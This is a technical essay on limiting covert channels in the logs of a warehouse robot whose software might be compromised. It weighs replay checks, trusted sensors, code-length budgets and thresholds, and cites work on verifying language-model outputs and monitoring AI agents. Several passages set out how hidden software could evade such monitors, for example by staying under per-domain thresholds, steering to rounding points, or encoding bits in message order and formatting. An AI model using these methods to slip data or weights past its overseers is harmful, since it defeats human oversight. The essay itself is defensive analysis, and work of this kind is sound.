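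Trusted taps stop the software from writing into the recording. They work whatever the secret is, so they protect passwords, maps and model weights alike. They require a device on every sensor and a lot of storage, since one camera at 480 megabits a second produces 5.2 terabytes a day. The robot also still controls where the camera points. A tapped image of the left aisle is genuine, but the robot's decision to look there may carry one bit of hidden information.

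Crandall and colleagues suggest an easier check, which is to change the secret and see whether the program requests different inputs. A different card number, for example, should not change which disk block a program requests. They also propose analysing every type of recorded event with an existing method for timing channels. This could cover every leak that the replays miss, because any such leak must pass through the recording. For programs that do need different inputs for different secrets, they propose "entropy trees", in which the recording branches wherever the events differ. They left all of this to future work.

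### Replaying a program that holds the secret

A program might store the warehouse's wireless password and hide part of it in the last digits of its distance estimates. If the gate replays a copy of that program, the copy has the same password and produces the same digits. The residual is zero, and I(M;Y) includes everything the program leaks.

Rinberg and colleagues' guarantee excludes any model that reveals its own weights as part of its intended behaviour. If the approved model itself leaks the weights, their check finds no differences.

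Replaying with a different password would expose this leak, as well as the keyed turns that pass every statistical test. The replay keeps the random numbers and the program's key fixed, so changing the password changes the turn. The comparison has to stop at the turn because the later sensor readings come from the route the robot actually took.

The 11 replays needed to rule out a one-bit leak would take 11 computers as fast as the robot's, or 11 hours on one such computer for each hour of log. Crandall and colleagues describe an earlier system, TightLip, that runs one twin of the program with the sensitive inputs removed. This takes less computation, but TightLip's designers intended it for faulty or badly configured programs rather than Trojans, and a single comparison would miss a one-bit leak about half the time.

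Changing the secret works only if the owner knows what the secret is and can replace every copy. Crandall and colleagues assume that the secret enters through a special device that marks it as secret. A robot that has run for a month may have an encrypted copy somewhere in memory, and that copy stays the same when the owner changes the original. The owner can avoid this by starting from a state saved before the secret arrived, but then has to replay everything since. The method suits passwords and keys that shouldn't affect the robot's work. It doesn't work for the map of the building or the weights of the neural network that drives the robot, because changing them changes honest behaviour too.

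A separately built program that never had access to the secret covers more cases, including secrets the owner doesn't know the robot has. However, it takes work to write and makes the check less precise. If two honest programs can differ by 5 millimetres either way, and the log gives whole millimetres, the gate has to accept 11 values for each position. At 100 positions a second, this allows 346 bits a second, compared with less than 1 bit for exact replay of a suitably rounded result. Reporting one position a minute, rounded to 10 centimetres, reduces the allowance to about 144 bits a day. The approach works less well for neural networks, because a separately trained one would often choose different movements.

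Rinberg and colleagues suggest using a version of the code saved before the attacker got in as the reference, which takes less work than writing a new program. Its output should also match the robot's honest output much more closely than a new program's would. However, it offers no protection if the robot was already compromised when it arrived, and the owner needs a new trusted version after every legitimate update.

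### Counting the robot's choices

Even a trustworthy second program can't predict which of eight equally good routes the robot will take. The owner has to count that choice, by predicting it from the issued commands and whatever the trusted sensors recorded beforehand, and not from the motion that followed. The limit is then

I(M;X) ≤ H(choices) + H(X|Y)

H(choices) is the sum of each choice's entropy, given the commands and the record up to that moment. This holds if the commands contain none of the message and the software affects the trusted record only through the listed choices. The delivery robot's routes add 300 bits a day to the limit, whatever the secret is.

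It is much better to keep the trusted wheel sensor and add the route choices to the limit separately than to ignore observed motion altogether. Suppose the issued commands predict the wheel speed with a typical error of 20 counts, while the trusted sensor predicts it to within 2. Using only the commands, each reading takes 6.37 bits instead of 3.05, so the residual rises from 305 to 637 bits a second. That adds 29 million bits a day to the limit to account for 300 bits of route choices.

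Small movements also belong on the list of choices unless something other than the software controls them. A trusted motor controller could drive the robot along its route and leave the software to choose only the route. The controller could also add random noise. In one simulated task, Chang and colleagues found that noise with 3.3 times the spread of the hidden pattern cut the share of messages decoded correctly from 100% to 24.5%, where guessing gives 12.5%. The average distance to the goal rose by only 0.3%, although the noise changed the motor commands by 72%. A robot that needs precise movements might not tolerate such a large change, and the noise wouldn't hide which aisle the robot took.

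A trusted scheduler could choose the routes instead, so that they contribute no bits. But robots sometimes have to go around obstacles. If the predictor gives the scheduled route a probability of 95% and divides the other 5% equally among the seven alternatives, following the schedule adds 0.07 bits and a detour adds 7.1. A day with five detours comes to 43 bits. To avoid stopping an honest robot on a day with unusually many obstacles, the owner might allow for 18 detours, or 134 bits, which is less than half of the original 300.

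### Why 300 bits a day can matter

The table compares the route choices with small movements and sensor noise. The two bottom rows assume that the log includes the full readings.

| Source | Bits a day | In the residual? | Time to send a 128-bit key | Time to send a one-terabyte model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of route | 300 | no | 10 hours | 73 million years |
| Small movements of one robot | 17,000 | no | 11 minutes | 1.3 million years |
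| Noise of one wheel sensor | 26 million | yes | under half a second | 800 years |
| Camera noise | 16 trillion | yes | less than one frame | 12 hours |

The second row assumes that the measured rate of 0.2 bits a second would hold for longer messages. Chang and colleagues tested only short messages and regard error correction for longer ones as the next step.

The route choices are negligible while the robot sends the full wheel log, because the noise in the log can carry 88,000 times as much information. They start to matter when the owner removes the noise. A report with 84 possible values, sent every five minutes, can carry about 1,840 bits a day, and the route choices would add a sixth to that. If the gate builds the entire log from trusted sensors, the residual will be zero, but the robot may still be able to leak information through its own choices, and these may be the only way left.

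A low leak rate does little to protect a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, illustrate this with a channel in which each bit takes twice as long to send as the one before. Its long-run capacity is zero, yet it sends the first 4 bits without error in 15 units of time. They propose a "small message criterion" that considers the length of the message and how accurately it arrives, as well as capacity. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* likewise separates systems that fail once a small, fixed amount of information leaks from systems that fail only if information leaks fast enough. A robot that holds a key is in the first group, and one that holds only a large model is in the second.

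The owner can replace keys regularly, but has to do it well before the robot could have sent a whole one. At 3 bits a delivery, a 128-bit key takes 43 deliveries. If the owner changed it every 33 deliveries, about every eight hours, the receiver would have 29 bits left to guess, which a computer can do quickly. Changing it every 10 deliveries would leave 98 bits, far too many to guess.

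## When a wrong model makes the limit false

Even if the trusted record contains none of the message, the predictor can still be wrong. The owner may have misjudged the noise, a tyre may have worn since calibration, or the predictor may leave out something the receiver can see. Some mistakes only waste budget, so the owner loses log data or blocks an honest robot. Others make the stated limit false, so the log can carry more hidden content than the owner thinks. A wrong noise figure can do either, depending on how the owner uses it.

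### Computed entropy and charged code length

Suppose the owner believes the wheel's errors have a standard deviation of 2 counts, but it is really 4. The owner could put the 2 into the Gaussian formula without looking at any logs:

log2(2) + 2.05 = 3.05 bits a reading

The true conditional entropy is log2(4) + 2.05, or 4.05 bits. The owner would state a limit of 305 bits a second for a log that has 405 unpredicted bits a second. Software that replaced the noise with encrypted data of the same distribution could use nearly all 405. The difference of 100 bits a second adds up to 8.6 million bits over a day, enough for 163,000 card numbers.

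Alternatively, the gate could charge for each reading as it arrives, by adding the reading's code length to a running total. With the same wrong model, an error of e counts costs

log2(2√(2π)) + (e²/8) log2(e₀)

The first term is 2.326 bits. The average of e² is now 16, so the second term averages 2 × 1.443, or 2.885 bits, and the total is 5.21 bits a reading. The limit is sound because this total is more than the true 4.05 bits. The extra 1.16 bits come from the misspecified model.

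| Assumed noise, counts | True noise, counts | True entropy, bits | Computed from the model, bits | Charged on average, bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 3.05 | 3.05 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 4 | 4.05 | 3.05 | 5.21 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.05 | 4.05 | 3.51 |

The entropy computed from a wrong model can be too low or too high, but the average code length under that model is never below the true entropy. Overestimating the noise adds 0.46 unnecessary bits per reading and underestimating it adds 1.16, so an owner who is unsure of the noise level should guess high.

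An hourly budget set for 2-count noise allows about 1.10 megabits. A robot with 4-count noise would use that up in about 35 minutes, and the gate would hold back the rest of the hour's log. This inconveniences the owner, but by the counting lemma the released log still can't carry more than the budget.

If the log is coarser, and the gate sends its prediction plus one of three 8-count steps, doubling the noise raises the honest average from 31 to 122 bits a second. But the most the software can send is still log2(3) bits a reading, or 158 bits a second, because that limit does not depend on the noise.

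Measuring the code length also exposes the model's error quickly. Under the model, one second of readings should take about 305 bits, with a standard deviation of 10, but the gate measures about 521. However, the excess doesn't show whether the model is wrong or the software is hiding a message, because either would increase the code length.

Paxson, Christodorescu and colleagues (2013) used a similar method on real traffic in *Practical Comprehensive Bounds on Surreptitious Communication Over DNS*. DNS translates website names into network addresses, and a program can hide data in the names it looks up. The researchers compressed each computer's lookups for each domain and used the compressed size to estimate how much data the lookups could carry. Compression was lossless, so a poor compressor could only make the estimate too high. They tried several compressors and kept the smallest result.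 Strictly, recording which compressor was chosen requires up to 11 more bits, but that is negligible here. When they planted leaks of known size, the estimates were 5% to 11% too high.

### Thresholds above the average

Honest logs vary, so the gate has to accept some that are longer than average. Suppose a robot sends a status message every minute. Out of every 1,000 honest messages, 999 have a code length of 20 bits and one, sent after an unusual event, has a code length of 400 bits. The average is 20.4 bits. To avoid blocking the unusual messages, the owner sets the threshold at 400 bits.

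The software can now use all 400 bits every time, which comes to 576,000 bits a day. Honest messages average about 29,000 bits a day, so an owner who reported that average as the limit would understate it by a factor of 20.

As with the error dumps, the first view fails. The second view remains correct as long as the owner states the threshold as the limit, as Rinberg and colleagues do by counting the tokens their check would accept.

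The noise model also has a flaw. On the largest model tested, about 0.1% of correctly chosen tokens received the worst possible suspicion score. The "suspicious" category, at up to 3 bits a token, was partly meant to address this.

For the status messages, the repair is a daily budget on top of the 400-bit threshold. Allowing for ten long messages a day gives

1,430 × 20 + 10 × 400 = 32,600 bits

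An honest robot would exceed this on fewer than one day in a million, and the software's daily capacity would fall by 94%.

The budget has to cover everything the robot sends. Paxson and colleagues set their threshold at 4,096 bytes a day for each combination of computer and domain. They acknowledge that an attacker could stay just below the threshold on each of many domains. With 50 domains, a single computer could leak about 200 kilobytes a day. Separate thresholds for 50 types of robot message would have the same weakness. For DNS, the researchers suggest also counting all of a computer's outside lookups together.

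### Changing conditions

Logs with no hidden content also change over time. Rain makes wheels slip, bearings wear out, a software update changes how the robot calculates its position, and a new warehouse may have rougher floors. An enforced budget stays valid through all of this, but these logs start to exceed it. The easiest way to stop the false alarms is to raise the threshold.

Paxson and colleagues found that lowering the threshold from 4,096 to 256 bytes at an industrial research laboratory would have given the security analysts about 50 times as many domains to investigate. At 4,096 bytes, they had about two a week. The researchers raised the threshold to 10 kilobytes for networks where the data combined many users, to limit their own work. These thresholds reflect the time available for investigations, and 4,096 bytes is enough for 618 card numbers.

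Their system also stops flagging a domain once an analyst has judged it harmless. This saves a lot of repeated work, but an attacker who later took over that domain would face no threshold.

Suppose a worn tyre on the robot doubles the wheel noise from 2 counts to 4. The gate starts blocking the log 35 minutes into each hour, so the owner raises the hourly budget from 1.10 to 1.88 megabits, and the stated limit has to rise with it. When someone replaces the tyre, honest logs return to 1.10 megabits an hour, but the owner gets no alert that the budget is now too large. That leaves 0.78 megabits an hour of unused budget that the software could fill with hidden content.

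Refitting the predictor to the new noise would have required a budget of only 1.46 megabits. In either case, the owner should first check that the software isn't adding the noise.

Uncertainty about honest noise weakens the first view more. If the gate has an exact model of the noise, the number of extra bits the software can add with little risk of detection grows only with the square root of the log's length. *Covert Communication with Finite Blocklength in AWGN Channels* (2017) notes that hidden content can grow in proportion to the amount of data when the watcher is unsure of the noise level. *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026) makes the same point about uncertainty in the channel's statistics generally.

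For the wheel, suppose the owner knows only that the honest noise is between 2 and 2.2 counts. If it is really 2, the software could widen it to 2.2 from the first day and stay within the expected range. This adds log2(1.1), or about 0.14, bits a reading. Over an hour that is about 49,500 bits, compared with 720 when the gate has the exact noise level, and the software can add that much again every hour.

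Recalibrating separately for each situation narrows the range. *GridAnchor* (2026), a system that checks the claims of AI agents running an energy network, does this by sorting claims into six classes. It compares each new claim's score with the scores of n honest claims from the same class, and calculates

p = (1 + number of honest scores at least as high) / (n + 1)

A robot's gate could do the same with code lengths. Suppose the owner has recorded 99 honest hours in the rain, and a new rainy hour has a longer code than any of them. Then p is 1/100. A gate that blocks hours with p of 1% or less will block an honest hour at most 1% of the time.

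This guarantee requires the old and new hours to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability. Rainy hours with a new tyre are not exchangeable with rainy hours with a worn one. The method also needs a lot of data, because p can't fall below 1/(n + 1). A false-alarm rate of one in a million would take about a million honest hours for each situation. The method controls only false alarms, so the longest code the gate accepts still sets the limit on hidden content.

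An owner with little data can add a reserve. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues build one into their estimate of the honest mismatch rate. With their settings, even if none of the 125 calibration answers had a mismatch above a given gap, the monitor would allow for up to 5.6% of honest answers having one. This reserve makes attacks slower to detect but protects honest servers from false alarms. A robot's owner could add 5% to the hourly budget for the same reason, but would then have to state the limit as 1.16 megabits instead of 1.10.

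### Inputs that someone else influences

An average measured in ordinary use also applies only if nobody chooses the conditions to suit a leak. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (Kezins, 2026) reports that replay checks on language models slowed a thief by a factor of about 146–254, but only 60–118 when an attacker influenced the inputs.

A robot's software can influence conditions by choosing where to stop. When replayed distances were logged in whole millimetres, the gate had to accept either of two values for about one entry in 500, because the distance was almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. At 100 entries a second, that leaves room for an average of 0.2 bits of hidden content a second while the robot drives.

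If the robot stops at one of these halfway points, the gate has to accept two values for every entry. The leak can then reach 100 bits a second, 500 times the average. A robot that stops at random has about a 1 in 500 chance of stopping at a halfway point, but software that can make small adjustments can repeat them until the robot reaches one.

The first view fails here because its average came from ordinary driving. Under the second view, the gate adds 1 bit to the total for each entry with two acceptable values and stops releasing entries when the total reaches the budget. A simpler repair, under the third view, is to send the gate's own replayed distance, so that the software has no choice of value wherever the robot stops.

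Budgets have a drawback if outsiders can influence the inputs. Someone could shine a flickering light into the robot's camera, making genuine images less predictable until they used up the budget and blocked the log. The limit would hold, but the operator would lose the images. The owner could give the camera a separate budget so that this didn't also block battery readings and alarms, but the stated limit would have to be the sum of the two budgets. The robot's own choices, such as its route, still need a separate count.

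### Features nobody counted

Suppose the gate rebuilds all of a robot's messages from the trusted record, so that their contents carry nothing. The robot sends ten different messages a minute, and its software chooses their order. The order alone can carry

log2(10!) = 21.8 bits

which is enough to send a 53-bit card number in three minutes. If the software can also leave messages out, the figure rises to 23.2 bits. If it can choose whether to send each of the ten messages once or twice, this adds another bit per message.

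All three views can fail if they leave out a feature that the receiver can read. The limit on the contents is still correct, but the receiver can learn more than that limit. Paxson and colleagues showed this by sending a 10,000-byte file using only the timing of DNS lookups. An estimate based on the names alone accounted for 0.8% of the file. When they used the type of lookup to carry the file instead, the same estimate accounted for 0.6%. In both tests, the estimates for names, timing and types together covered the whole file.

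Formatting can also carry hidden data. DNS ignores capitalization when it looks up a name but usually passes it on, so an attacker's server can read one bit from each letter. In a robot's log, the software could choose between "1.5" and "1.50", or between one space and two. The gate can remove these choices by writing the text itself.

The number of bits counted for timing depends on how precisely the receiver can measure it. Paxson and colleagues assumed a precision of 10 milliseconds because delivery times vary, but in the measurements behind this choice, delivery times varied by less than that for a quarter of the computers. For lookups about a second apart, 10-millisecond precision gives roughly 100 distinguishable times, or 6.6 bits. A precision of 1 millisecond would give 10 bits, so the estimate based on 10 milliseconds would be about a third too low.

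Cankaya and colleagues found several features of this kind in their data-centre gateway, which releases packets every 10 milliseconds. On a fast link, one release can contain up to 625,000 small packets, so the number of packets can carry about 19 bits per release, or 1,900 bits a second. The order of packets from different connections can carry far more. Cankaya and colleagues propose sending a fixed number of packets for each connection, in a fixed order.

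The sender could still transmit hidden data by faking hardware failures. Cankaya and colleagues expect about 96 failures a day at a site with 200,000 processors. The sender could interrupt an answer at any of 8,000 points, so each failure could carry 13 bits, or about 1,250 bits a day in total. This estimate leaves out the choice of which answers to interrupt. At the full output they assume, the site would produce about 4.3 billion answers of that length a day, and choosing 96 of them could carry another 2,600 bits to a receiver who saw all the traffic. Cankaya and colleagues suggest checking for suspicious failure rates and, if necessary, having the gateway add fake failures.

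A robot's gate can send a report of fixed length and field order every five minutes. If the software supplies nothing, the gate sends a report marked "no data". The software could still signal 1 bit per report by choosing which of the day's 288 reports to leave empty. If the gate stops for the rest of the day after the third empty report, there are about 4 million possible patterns, so the owner can state a reserve of 22 bits a day to cover them.

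A fixed schedule is harder to keep when a program's running time is unpredictable. *Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a device that delays a program's outputs so that their timing carries only a limited amount of information, though this reduces performance. *Predictive Mitigation of Timing Channels for Interactive Systems* explains how such a device can release outputs on a set schedule and, when the program misses a release, switch to a new schedule chosen so that further switches become rare.

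For example, a gate could start with releases one second apart and double the interval after each miss. The program could then miss at most 16 releases in a day, and the pattern of misses would carry less than 220 bits. If the interval stayed at one second, the program could miss or meet each of 86,400 releases, and the pattern would carry 86,400 bits. But after 16 misses the next release would be 18 hours away, so the method suits programs that are rarely late.

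The table lists each failure and its repair. A limit that is "too low" is false, because more hidden content can leave than the owner has stated.

| Failure | Direction of error | View affected | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner computes entropy from a noise figure that is too small | Limit too low | First, and third if it relies on the honest average | Charge the actual code length, or count every permitted output |
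| Gate charges code length with the wrong noise figure | Limit true, budget wasted | Second | Refit the predictor |
| Threshold is far above the honest average | Average too low as a limit | First | Enforce a total for everything sent, and state that total |
| Conditions change and the budget stays the same | Limit true, honest robots blocked | Second | Recalibrate by situation, with a stated reserve |
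| Owner raises the threshold to stop false alarms | Old limit too low, new limit may be loose | Second | Find the cause, state the new limit, and lower it when conditions improve |
| Someone influences the inputs | Measured average too low | First | Enforce a budget, or send the replayed value |
| Predictor omits timing, order, length, omission or retransmission | Limit too low | All three | Fix the schedule and format, and state a reserve for what remains |
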